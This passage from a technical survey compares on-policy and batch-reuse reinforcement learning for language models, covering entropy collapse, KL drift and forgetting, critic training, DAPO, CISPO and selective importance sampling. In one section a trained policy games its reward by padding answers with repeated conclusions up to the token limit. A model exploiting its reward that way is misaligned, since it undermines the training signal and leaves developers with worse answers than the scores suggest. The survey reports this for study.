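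The runs also differ in mini-batch size. Each step averages over 4,096 answers in one run and 2,048 in the run with two updates, which makes the latter's gradient about 1.4 times as noisy. Noisier gradients didn't lower entropy in the Skywork controls, so noise probably doesn't explain the entropy gap. A 128/128/1 run would have tested this directly.

### Varied wording and varied solutions

Hao and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU and with Rep-5, a repetition rate based on five-token sequences. Both range from 0 to 100 here, and lower values mean more variety.

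| Test | Self-BLEU, 1 update | Self-BLEU, 2 updates | Rep-5, 1 update | Rep-5, 2 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61.80 | 74.45 | 15.56 | 18.11 |
| AIME 2024 | 62.54 | 69.60 | 19.75 | 25.71 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.76 | 69.99 | 20.74 | 27.27 |

The strict on-policy model wrote more varied text on every test by both measures. The Self-BLEU gap fits its higher entropy, because a policy that spreads probability more evenly over possible next tokens will vary its wording more from one sample to the next. Rep-5 is harder to interpret because longer texts have more chances to contain repetition, and the paper doesn't give answer lengths. If the model with two updates wrote longer answers, some of the difference in repetition could come from length.

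Neither measure shows whether the model tries different ways of solving a problem, and the pass@k scores at large k are a better test of that. Self-BLEU falls when two answers use the same method in different words, and it rises when two answers use different methods but both begin by restating the problem.

By that test, the strict on-policy model wasn't more diverse. On AIME 2025, it leads by about 2 points with one, two or four attempts, has no lead at eight, and trails by 4 points at 16. On AIME 2024, it leads by 0.5 to 1.9 points at every number of attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 4-point deficit means it solved an average of 18.8 problems, compared with 20 with reuse. That difference is too small to show that reuse helped, but the result makes it hard to argue that higher entropy helped the model find more solutions.

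The strict on-policy model's advantage on AIME 2025 was that it solved problems more reliably. On the problems each model solved at least once, accuracy (pass@1 divided by pass@16) was about 61% for the strict on-policy model and 54% for the other model.

### The length-weighted baseline

The paper's second contribution is a new baseline for the advantage. In theory, the baseline that minimizes gradient variance is the average reward weighted by the squared size of each answer's gradient. Computing those sizes is impractical, so Hao and colleagues assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, which makes the weight proportional to the answer's length. If a correct answer has 2,000 tokens and a wrong one 6,000, the baseline is 2,000/8,000 = 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. They tested this baseline in a separate experiment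 with one update per batch in both runs, so its gains don't come from the update schedule. Compared with GRPO's usual advantage, pass@1 changed by +0.2 points on MATH-500, +0.5 on AIME 2024 and −0.2 on AIME 2025. KL was lower at similar entropy, while Self-BLEU hardly changed. The largest gain was in pass@16 on AIME 2025, from 81.33 to 85.33, a difference of about one problem. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and the new method doesn't, so these differences may not come from the baseline alone.

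### Does drift predict forgetting?

Hao and colleagues value low KL because they expect it to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness, safety or factual accuracy that can come with training for reward. They didn't measure that loss. They tested only mathematics, with a rule-based checker and no reward model, so they didn't test whether models exploit reward errors either. Research on forgetting examines whether less drift preserves other abilities.

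The best-known study is *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either GRPO without a drift penalty or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from another source. They then tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO lost much less performance on these benchmarks than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

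To find out why, they designed an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A three-layer network learned to recognize items of clothing and to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one. Further training on the digits alone made it forget the clothing. A quadratic curve based on KL from the starting network, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The change in the weights reached an R² of at most 0.58. Lambert quotes the 0.96 in his textbook, but the R² for KL in the language models was 0.71.

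A further test supports a causal link between drift and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point in KL divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so low drift seems to protect old abilities regardless of the training method.

They explain the low drift of reinforcement learning by arguing that it reweights answers the model already gives. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time could reach 100% by dropping its wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the original model would then be log(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats, and every other way of reaching 100% gives a larger divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under conditions neural networks don't generally meet, policy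 gradient training with a yes-or-no reward converges to the solution with the smallest divergence.

### Where the link breaks down

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each cell gives KL from the starting model, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

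| Trained on | Imitating its own correct answers | Imitating a larger model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Arithmetic (Countdown) | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |

Within each task, GRPO has by far the lowest KL and causes the least forgetting. But of the two kinds of imitation, the one with higher KL causes less forgetting in two of the three tasks. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. GRPO on Countdown has a higher KL than imitation of a larger model on IFEval, yet GRPO caused no forgetting, while the imitation led to a 26-point loss.

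*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) gives a similar counterexample from a small experiment with a different measure of drift. It compares supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. Drift was almost identical, at 0.01093 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.01092 for distillation, but the fine-tuned model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model retained 95%.

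One reason for such exceptions may be that researchers usually measure KL on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on a series of recent reasoning tasks, and reinforcement learning did cause severe forgetting. GRPO's usual drift penalty, which applies only to prompts from the current task, didn't reduce it and made new tasks harder to learn. They prove a bound on the loss of average reward on an old task,

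loss ≤ B √( H D / 2 ),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and D is the average KL per token on the old task's prompts. The guarantee is weak for long answers. With a reward of 0 or 1, 1,000 tokens and a KL of only 0.0001 per token, it still allows a loss of 22 percentage points. Luo and colleagues accept KL on the new task as a substitute for D only if the two tasks are similar enough.

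*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on alignment. It reports experiments in which models were fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with many settings. The further a model moved from its starting point in KL, the lower its scores for safety and helpfulness, although larger models lost less. Drift during mathematics training can therefore damage the qualities that Hao and colleagues had in mind.

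### Forgetting and updates per batch

None of these results shows whether a second update on the same batch increases forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues came closest, with some GRPO runs that made one pass over each batch and others that made two, but they pooled the results. They also list online training on off-policy data among the things they did not study. Chen and colleagues at Princeton always updated the model right after sampling, so they had no reused-batch runs.

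The Princeton group did test older data in supervised fine-tuning. When the model trained on correct answers it had generated before fine-tuning began, it forgot a lot. When it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing and matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new task. Each pass covered at least 12,000 prompts in batches of 128, so the model trained on many answers dozens of steps after generating them. Answers one step old, as in the Microsoft experiment, therefore seem unlikely to cause much forgetting by themselves, though supervised fine-tuning doesn't use importance ratios or negative advantages.

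The forgetting results also involve very large differences in KL. In the two small models with reported KL, imitation produced between 8 and 32 times as much as GRPO. GRPO's scores on other tasks never fell by more than 1.6 points. A curve fitted across such a wide range of KL is weak evidence about two GRPO runs that differ by one update per batch.

How long and how hard a developer trains may matter more. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported, and that pushing for the last gains on a new task can cause severe forgetting even when the model learns from its own outputs. A fair test of reuse would therefore compare runs at equal accuracy on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues could make a first attempt without new training by separating their existing GRPO runs into one-pass and two-pass runs.

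## A record of 74 training runs from Luxembourg

The Skywork and Microsoft teams planned their comparisons but ran most settings only once. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a group led from the University of Luxembourg, covers many more runs, but they were much less controlled. Its appendix reports how often training became unstable in 74 of the group's own runs on mathematics problems. Of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 that used one update. Entropy collapsed in some of the failed runs and kept rising in others. The runs also differed in reward, starting model, answer length and clipping, so the count alone can't show that the extra updates caused the failures.

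### The project behind the runs

The record is a by-product of work on PPO's value function, or critic. Many developers have switched from PPO to GRPO, which has no critic, partly because PPO was often unstable on long chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues instead keep the critic, train it on checked answers, freeze it, and then use its predictions as the reward in place of the checker. In the final version, called RFPO (Reward-Free Policy Optimization), a rollout gets a reward of 1 if the critic's score, corrected for answer length, is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

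All 74 runs start from Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with four billion weights. The researchers first trained it to imitate 45,000 worked solutions, then applied PPO with a checker. In early runs they took 2 to 16 updates on each batch of 256 to 1,024 rollouts, and both ordinary PPO and reward-free training became unstable. They then switched to one update on the whole batch. The record includes runs from before and after the switch.

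### Counting the failures

A run's starting entropy is its average entropy over the first ten steps. A run "collapses" if entropy falls below 0.35 times that value and "diverges" if it rises above 1.8 times that value. Every other run counts as stable. The main RFPO runs started at about 0.32 nats, so their limits were about 0.11 nats for collapse and 0.58 nats for divergence.

The table divides the runs into four groups that don't overlap. The second and third rows follow from the published totals by subtraction.

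| Updates per batch | Rollouts per batch | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| More than 1, all other settings | 256 to 1,024 | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| 1 | 256 or 512 | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 1 | 1,024 | 25 | 0 |

Runs with several updates failed at every batch size the group tried. A larger batch didn't help in the Skywork experiments either.

It is harder to explain why entropy rose in some failed runs and fell in others. In the Skywork runs, reuse on its own always lowered entropy, which rose sharply only after the team added an entropy bonus or loosened the upper clipping limit to 1.28. Most of the early Luxembourg runs with several updates also used a limit of 1.28. This may explain some of the runs in which entropy rose, but the appendix doesn't break down the failures by direction and clipping limit.

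### Small steps instead of clipping

Clipping has no effect when a batch gets only one update. In every such run, the logged share of clipped tokens and the KL from the behaviour policy were exactly zero, so PPO's limit on policy change can't have kept these runs stable. Li and colleagues conclude that stability comes from keeping each update small and averaging it over many rollouts.

The researchers report the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector. Over the last ten steps, its median was 0.10 in the runs with one update on 1,024 rollouts, and between 0.27 and 0.89 in the groups with several updates. But they trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so at the same learning rate a gradient five times smaller doesn't produce a step five times smaller. The policy does move less in total between one set of fresh rollouts and the next, because it takes one step instead of eight.

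The lower norm may reflect averaging. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that the gradient norm is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size (an exponent of −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts). If a trainer splits 256 rollouts into eight parts, each step averages over 32 rollouts, compared with 1,024 in the stable group. If the same exponent holds for batches this small, the norm should be about five times as high as in the stable group. The observed norms were about three to nine times as high, so they are not evidence of additional harm from stale data.

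The case for averaging over many rollouts is stronger. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate how closely a batch gradient points in the direction of the true policy gradient by

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the number of rollouts and ν, the noise scale, is the variance of the gradient estimate relative to the squared length of its mean. The constant c is the cosine between that mean and the true gradient, and equals 1 for an unbiased estimate. Suppose c = 1 and ν = 1,000. A step on 32 rollouts then has an expected cosine of 0.18, which is close to a random direction, while a step on 1,024 rollouts reaches 0.71. The formula matched measurements in simulated control tasks, where GRPO's noise scale ranged from 13 to about 4,000. Nobody has measured it in the Luxembourg runs.

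However, Skywork's small-batch controls suggest that noise alone is unlikely to explain the lost entropy. The Luxembourg record has no such controls, so it can't separate the effects of noisy steps from those of stale data or total movement of the weights.

### What the two checks rule out

Li and colleagues list the other differences between their runs and check two of them:

- **Starting model.** The failures with several updates came from three different starting checkpoints, so one bad checkpoint can't explain them all.
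- **Upper clipping limit.** Eight runs with several updates used the final recipe's symmetric range of 0.8 to 1.2, and all eight failed. Of the other 21, 15 failed. The looser limit therefore wasn't the reason that reuse failed, even if it influenced the direction.

Neither check accounts for differences in reward. The runs with one update on 1,024 rollouts were also the ones that used the final RFPO reward. The eight single-update failures all used 256 or 512 rollouts, and none used that reward. Three had no checked answers and no calibrated substitute, four used the critic's raw score, and one applied a fixed threshold without correcting for length. The researchers therefore don't blame the single update for these failures. Poor rewards could also have caused some of the 23 failures with several updates, but the appendix doesn't sort those by reward.

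Other runs in the paper make it less likely that the reward alone explains the failures. Four runs with one update on 1,024 rollouts used the critic's score without the threshold, and their entropy stayed within the limits. One of them also had no length correction, so its reward was essentially the raw score that four of the failed runs used, but it lasted only 87 steps. An ordinary PPO run with a checker and one update on 512 rollouts was stable for 500 steps. This suggests that a poor reward or a smaller batch was tolerable alone but risky in combination. However, these are only a few runs, and none of them shows how several updates would have worked with the final reward.

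Answer length is another uncontrolled difference. The appendix gives limits of 8,192 to 20,480 tokens, but the main runs had a limit of 5,120, so the real range was wider. Length could matter because, as Wei and colleagues prove for a bounded reward, the upper bound on gradient variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens:

V ≤ C H,

where H is the length and C bounds the average squared gradient of a single token's log-probability. Going from 5,120 to 20,480 tokens quadruples the bound, although the actual variance may grow less. If the runs with several updates tended to have longer answers, some of their instability could come from length.

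Li and colleagues dropped every run shorter than 60 steps, including all three with 16 updates per batch. If some of those runs broke down early, the remaining record makes reuse look safer than it was. But researchers also stop runs because of bugs or changes of plan, and the appendix gives neither the number of dropped runs nor the reasons they ended.

Longer runs also have more time to cross the limits. In the main RFPO runs, entropy fell from 0.32 to about 0.21 over 300 steps. At that pace it would reach the collapse limit around step 600, so a run with this slow decline could count as stable or failed depending on when it ended. The paper's supplementary files include a summary of all 74 runs, a possible starting point for comparing runs with similar rewards, lengths and answer limits.

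### Was the critic to blame?

Li and colleagues conclude more broadly from the record that "the cause was the update, not the critic." On this view, developers who abandoned PPO's critic were reacting to a bad training recipe.

The best evidence for this in the record is that all seven ordinary PPO runs with one update per batch were stable. If the runs were independent, a true failure rate of up to 35% would still be compatible with this result at the 95% level. The other single-update runs are weaker evidence about training a critic, because RFPO freezes the critic. The critic in the main PPO run had also trained for 800 steps beforehand, which may have made it unusually reliable. A direct test would add runs without a critic, at both one and several updates per batch.

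Results from elsewhere support part of the claim. The Skywork and NVIDIA teams saw entropy collapse with two or four updates per batch under GRPO, which has no critic, so reuse can cause this kind of failure without one. These results don't show that a critic is harmless when batches aren't reused.

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with nine billion weights on programming, mathematics and web search, always with one policy update per batch of 512 or 1,024 rollouts. Even so, reward collapsed repeatedly under ordinary PPO on the programming task, which gives graded scores instead of right or wrong. They trace the instability to two problems in the critic's training. First, leaving out answers that were cut off at the token limit teaches the critic to predict the reward of finished answers only, so the policy no longer has a direct incentive to finish. Second,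 problems whose scores vary widely dominate the critic's gradient.

Their remedy leaves cut-off answers out of the policy update but keeps them for the critic. It also gives problems with more variable scores less weight in the critic's loss,

weight ∝ 1 / (standard deviation of the problem's scores),

and splits each batch into four parts for the critic, while the policy still takes one step. Training then remained stable on all three tasks. In three repeats on the programming task, none of the runs with the full remedy collapsed, whereas two of three did when the researchers changed only the treatment of cut-off answers.

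The number of critic updates mattered too. Without the new weights, a run with one critic update per batch recovered from a drop in performance, but a run with four did not. With the weights, runs with either number of updates kept their gains. Limiting the policy to one update per batch therefore doesn't settle how often to update the critic, which depends on how noisy the critic's targets are.

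Zhou and colleagues judged stability by reward, used different tasks, and gave their critics only 30 steps of preparation, so their results don't directly contradict the Luxembourg study. But their runs do show that one policy update per batch isn't enough to make PPO stable. The Luxembourg claim is better supported in a narrower form, which is that reusing batches is one source of instability that developers may have mistaken for a fault in the critic.

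Some faults in the critic don't depend on the number of updates at all. Li, Yan and colleagues, a different group, trained PPO on the same base model and the same set of problems. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), they report that the critic's predictions stay nearly flat within an answer even when the real chance of success changes sharply. They trace part of this to the loss. Every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R, and the average squared error over T tokens splits into

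(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²,

where v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction. The last term penalizes any variation within the answer. A flat critic gives the policy little information about which tokens helped, even in a run whose entropy is perfectly stable.

### Stable entropy and falling accuracy

The Luxembourg criterion for stability covers only entropy, so the four runs that used the critic's score directly all count as stable, even though none kept its best accuracy. The table gives their pass@1 on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%. Correction strength is the size of the length correction's effect on the reward, relative to the gap in score between right and wrong answers.

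| Correction strength | Best score | Final score | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |

The last run reached the highest AIME 2026 score in the paper and then lost 13 points. Its answers repeated their conclusions more and more, from about 2 times per answer at the start to 68 times by step 250, until nearly all of them reached the token limit. Entropy fell only slightly, from 0.322 at the best score to 0.312 at step 250. The policy was exploiting the reward's remaining dependence on length, which strict on-policy updates do not prevent.

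Even the successful runs improved only modestly. After 300 steps, ordinary PPO averaged 41.8% on four tests and RFPO 41.1%, compared with 40.0% for the starting policy, which had already had 700 steps of PPO training. The appendix gives no test scores for the 23 failed runs with several updates, so it's unclear how much accuracy they lost, or whether any did well before their entropy crossed a limit.

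## Experiments in which more updates per batch helped

Reuse has done best in fairly short runs with a fixed budget of time or generated answers. When a small model was trained on programming, going from two to six updates per batch raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 17.7% without a collapse. In a study that included strict on-policy runs, reuse raised the smallest model's mathematics score by up to 2.6 points, but one reuse run with a larger model failed badly. DAPO, CISPO and the newer SIS change the clipping or the importance ratios so that heavy reuse works better, but their main results compare one form of reuse with another. The most closely matched experiments show a benefit from keeping older samples, but only for simulated robots.

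### Small models on mathematics

In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared one update per batch with both splitting the batch and repeating it. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 500 other MATH problems and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

Their strict on-policy method, DASH (Distributed-Aggregated Sampling Handler), generates 256 answers at once because generation is most efficient in large batches. It then computes gradients for eight answers at a time and adds them up for a single optimizer step. DASH also skips answers with an advantage between −0.1 and 0.1. With four answers per problem and a reward of 0 or 1, the smallest nonzero advantage is 0.25 in absolute value, so this filter removes only problems whose four answers are all right or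 all wrong.

With the smallest model, a standard GRPO implementation took 38.9 hours and DASH took 6.6, with almost the same MATH score (27.6% and 27.2%). Without the filter, DASH took 6.9 hours, so nearly all of the speedup came from generating in larger batches. Inefficient generation may therefore cause some of the slowness that leads developers to reuse batches.

One comparison run made three passes over each batch, and another split each batch into mini-batches of eight answers, which gives 32 updates for a batch of 256. Both took longer per batch than DASH, so Huang and colleagues stopped them after the same number of hours as DASH.

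| Model | Use of one batch | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | Before training | 22.6 | 30.3 |
| 0.5 billion weights | One update (DASH) | 27.2 | 31.1 |
| 0.5 billion weights | Three passes | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 billion weights | Split into mini-batches | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| 1.5 billion weights | Before training | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| 1.5 billion weights | One update (DASH) | 54.0 | 58.8 |
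| 1.5 billion weights | Three passes | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| 1.5 billion weights | Split into mini-batches | 36.0 | 8.1 |

The smallest model learned faster at first with both kinds of reuse, and scored higher after the same amount of time. But the margins are small. A lead of 2.6 points on 500 problems is 13 problems, and the difference has a standard error of almost 3 points if each model answered each problem once. Rewards also fluctuated more with reuse. Huang and colleagues credit off-policy updates with higher accuracy in their abstract, but rank the plain policy gradient above PPO's updates in their overview of the experiments.

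The results for the larger model are harder to interpret. According to the paper's list of settings, the runs with reuse had batches of 1,024 answers and three times the learning rate of the DASH runs. If the mini-batches still had eight answers, the failed run took 128 updates per batch, each on only two problems. Its failure could come from noisy gradients and large steps as much as from stale data.

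All of these runs also had a penalty on drift. When Huang and colleagues removed it from DASH, the smallest model reached 31.4% on MATH and 34.0% on GSM8K, better than either run with reuse. They report no runs with reuse but without the penalty, so it's unclear whether reuse would still have an advantage in that setting.

### Six updates per batch on programming problems

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain from extra passes over each batch. They mainly studied whether a model can learn to program from its own confidence, without test cases. The number of passes was one of several settings they varied.

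The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained on 6,753 programming problems with 64 problems per batch, 32 per mini-batch and 16 answers per problem. One pass over a batch therefore makes two updates, and three passes make six. GRPO's reward came from test cases. The other four rewards measured confidence: self-certainty (how far the next-token distribution is from uniform), token entropy (how low that distribution's entropy is), trajectory entropy (how probable the generated tokens were) and probability disparity (the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens). The table gives final accuracy on LiveCodeBench, averaged over four answers per problem, and, where the paper states it, the number of batches.

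| Reward | One pass | Three passes | Answers at the end of the three-pass run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases (GRPO) | 15.4 (100 batches) | 17.7 (103 batches) | About 3,600 tokens |
| Self-certainty | 9.3 (200) | 9.2 (103) | Very short |
| Token entropy | 13.9 (160) | 8.3 | At the length limit |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9 (170) | 13.2 (103) | About 1,340 tokens |
| Probability disparity | 13.3 (150) | 14.2 (79) | At the length limit |

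With test cases, the three-pass run peaked at 17.8% after 90 batches and stayed close to that level. Each setting has only one run, but the 2.3-point gain is much larger than the differences among the one-pass runs with 8, 12 and 16 answers per problem, which all ended between 15.3% and 15.6%. Both runs generated about 105,000 answers, but the three-pass run took about 620 optimizer steps and the one-pass run about 210.

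When the reward was the model's confidence, extra passes over each batch mostly made training fail sooner or in a different way. With self-certainty as the reward, performance fell to about 9% in half as many batches, and token entropy had its worst result. Extra updates make the policy optimize its reward faster, so they help only while the reward tracks real success.

The three-pass GRPO run also had a "clip ratio c = 10", which Jin and colleagues don't define. They used the verl library, so c is probably verl's second limit for tokens with a negative advantage, raised from its default of 3. With c = 10, such a token keeps its gradient even if it has become five times as likely. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a model for business use, describes a similar cap as protection against extreme gradients. A higher c would let training correct more of the negative-advantage tokens that have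 become much more likely, but at a greater risk of instability. It's unclear whether the one-pass run used the same value, though few ratios should be above 3 after only two updates.

Part of the gain may come from shorter answers. The limit was 8,192 tokens, and answers early in the confidence-based runs averaged about 7,300, so many were probably cut off. By the end, GRPO's answers averaged about 5,300 tokens with one pass and 3,600 with three. When Jin and colleagues tested the one-pass model after 80 batches with a limit of 16,000 tokens, it solved 17.9% of the problems, about as many as the three-pass model solved within 8,192. The extra updates may therefore have mainly taught the model to finish within the limit, which is useful but is a different skill from solving harder problems.

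The study shows that six updates per batch can beat two over about 100 batches. It doesn't include a run with one update per batch, so it doesn't show how strict on-policy training would have compared.

### DAPO and CISPO

*DAPO* (2025) is the best-known recipe with heavy reuse, at 16 updates per batch. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) credits it with higher accuracy than GRPO and describes these changes:

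- Clip-higher lets rare tokens gain probability faster.
- Every token in a group has the same weight. GRPO averages within each answer first, so an answer of 9,000 tokens counts as much as one of 1,000. In DAPO it counts nine times as much.
- A length penalty discourages very long answers.
- Dynamic sampling replaces problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, so that every problem in the batch contributes to the gradient.

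Of DAPO's changes to GRPO, only clip-higher depends on reuse, because clipping has no effect on the first update on each batch. The other changes would work just as well with one update per batch, so DAPO's lead over GRPO is little evidence about the value of reuse. Dynamic sampling may still make reuse safer, because it keeps the batch from shrinking as entropy falls. But it requires extra generation, which reuse is supposed to reduce.

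CISPO, from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company MiniMax, changes the treatment of clipped tokens. Its gradient for a token is

min( w, 1 + ε_high ) × A × ∇log π_θ,

where w is the importance ratio and A the advantage. If a token with a positive advantage has doubled in probability, DAPO with its upper limit of 1.28 removes the token's gradient. CISPO with the same limit keeps the gradient and gives it a weight of 1.28. In a controlled experiment with a Qwen2.5 model of 32 billion weights, MiniMax found CISPO twice as fast as DAPO.

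These headline comparisons of DAPO with GRPO and CISPO with DAPO help a developer choose a rule for heavy reuse, but they don't measure what the same model would have gained from one update per batch. The advantage also depends on the setting, since CISPO lost 19 points on the Countdown puzzle in the experiments with 2 and 16 updates described earlier. *Yuan3.0 Flash* reports that training with DAPO is unstable on large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks.

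### Treating old tokens as fresh

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Luxembourg group) introduces Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), which tries to make old data behave more like new data. SIS borrows from rejection sampling, a way to draw from one distribution using samples from another.

At each position, SIS finds M, the largest importance ratio of any possible next token. It accepts the token in the old answer with probability w/M, where w is that token's ratio. An accepted token gets a weight of 1, as if the current policy had generated it, and a rejected token keeps the weight w.

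Suppose the old policy gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the current policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so M is 1.2. SIS always accepts the first token and accepts the second two thirds of the time. The first token then makes up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333) = 60% of accepted tokens, the same as its probability under the current policy.

That match holds only for the accepted tokens. Unlike ordinary rejection sampling, SIS also keeps the rejected tokens, so the combined weights no longer correct exactly for the change in policy. In the example, the first token always has a weight of 1 instead of 1.2, and the second has an average weight of 0.93 instead of 0.8. SIS in effect pulls the weights towards 1, which lowers the noise but adds some bias.

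SIS also changes clipping, because it gives accepted tokens a weight of 1, which is always inside the clipping range. It is most likely to accept the tokens whose probability has risen most, and when the advantage is positive, these are the tokens that the upper limit would otherwise clip. Some of the benefit may therefore resemble that of clip-higher.

To save memory and time, the method looks for M only among the most likely tokens under the old policy, usually the top 10 to 50, and treats any token outside that set as rejected. This adds about 1% to the time per step.

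Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch. They kept the mini-batch size and the total of 1,600 optimizer steps the same, so the runs differ in the age of the data but not in gradient noise. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

| Method | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
| GRPO with SIS | 52.6 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
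| DAPO | 51.2 | 51.5 | 48.8 |
| DAPO with SIS | 55.1 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| GSPO | 52.4 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| GSPO with SIS | 53.5 | 52.2 | 50.2 |

SIS raised the average score in all nine cases, by 1.1 to 4.1 points. GRPO and DAPO scored higher with 16 updates and SIS than with 4 updates and no SIS, so handling old tokens better more than offset the added staleness. But every method scored lower with 16 updates than with 4, with or without SIS, and Li and colleagues conclude that staleness is harmful in itself. Without SIS, GRPO and DAPO scored no lower with 8 updates than with 4. The lowest setting was four updates, so the comparison lacks a run with one.

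With four updates, giving every token a weight of 1 scored 47.3, below ordinary GRPO. SIS accepted 80–95% of tokens, so the weights of the remaining 5–20% seem to matter a lot. SIS without clipping scored 51.8. CISPO, which has no acceptance test, scored 54.4, above GRPO with SIS and slightly below DAPO with SIS.

The entropy results are encouraging but incomplete. Entropy stayed well above zero for the first 400 steps in all the SIS runs on mathematics and search tasks. For the models without sub-networks, however, the published entropy curves don't include runs without SIS. The only direct comparison uses a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Under plain DAPO, that model's entropy fell to nearly zero and its accuracy peaked and then declined, which SIS partly prevented. Some of that instability has a different cause. The generation and training software can send the same token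 through different sub-networks, so their probabilities differ even before the first update.

### Matching updates and data

Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) designed a fairer test of reuse in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*. They trained on several earlier batches together with the newest one. The baseline was ordinary PPO, which already reuses data heavily on the simulated MuJoCo robot tasks they used. Scores on these tasks don't carry over to language models, but the design could.

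Adding three old batches to the newest one also quadruples the number of updates if the mini-batches stay the same size. Keeping the number of updates the same requires mini-batches four times as large. Montenegro and colleagues ran both versions, along with a control in which PPO makes four times as many passes over the newest batch alone.

The table shows this for a window of four batches. The counts are for Hopper, the one-legged robot, with 2,048 samples per batch. The scores are averages over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

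| Run | Updates per new batch | Samples per update (new ones) | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 10 passes | 320 | 64 (64) | 2,530 ± 137 | 2,430 ± 443 |
| PPO, 40 passes | 1,280 | 64 (64) | 1,190 ± 442 | 682 ± 138 |
| Four batches, same mini-batch size | 1,280 | 64 (16) | 3,220 ± 192 | 3,740 ± 546 |
| Four batches, same number of mini-batches | 320 | 256 (64) | 2,810 ± 157 | 2,820 ± 485 |

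The variety of the data matters: with 1,280 updates, forty passes over one batch ruined the policy, but spreading the updates over four batches improved it. The two runs with 320 updates also use the same number of new samples per update, so the higher scores in the last row come from the old samples alone, though on Walker2d the intervals overlap widely. Doubling the passes over the newest batch gave slightly higher averages on three of four tasks, but these differences were within the margin of error.

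More old data didn't always help. With eight batches and the original mini-batch size, Hopper's score fell to 2,130, below ordinary PPO. That run took 2,560 updates per new batch, each using only 8 new samples. Montenegro and colleagues suspect the cause was outdated advantages, which they deliberately didn't recompute. They also prove a lower bound on improvement that includes a penalty for the distance between the policies in the window. The current update can't reduce this penalty, which is a reason to keep the window short.

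They also tried a second importance ratio that divides by the average of all the policies in the window,

w = π_θ / [ (π_1 + … + π_n) / n ],

where n is the number of batches. The current policy is one of the n at the start of each round, so w can't exceed n at that point, while an ordinary ratio has no upper bound. As a result, clipping removes fewer old samples, but it may remove some new ones before the first update. Neither ratio was better on every task.

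A language model experiment could copy this design. A strict on-policy run would take one step on the answers to 64 new problems. A matched run would take one step on the same number of new answers plus those from the three previous batches. Two more runs would take four steps instead of one, the first using only the newest batch and the second using all four batches. Comparing the two one-step runs would measure the effect of adding old answers, and comparing the two four-step runs would show whether extra updates do less harm when the data is more varied.

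### Run length, clipping and diversity

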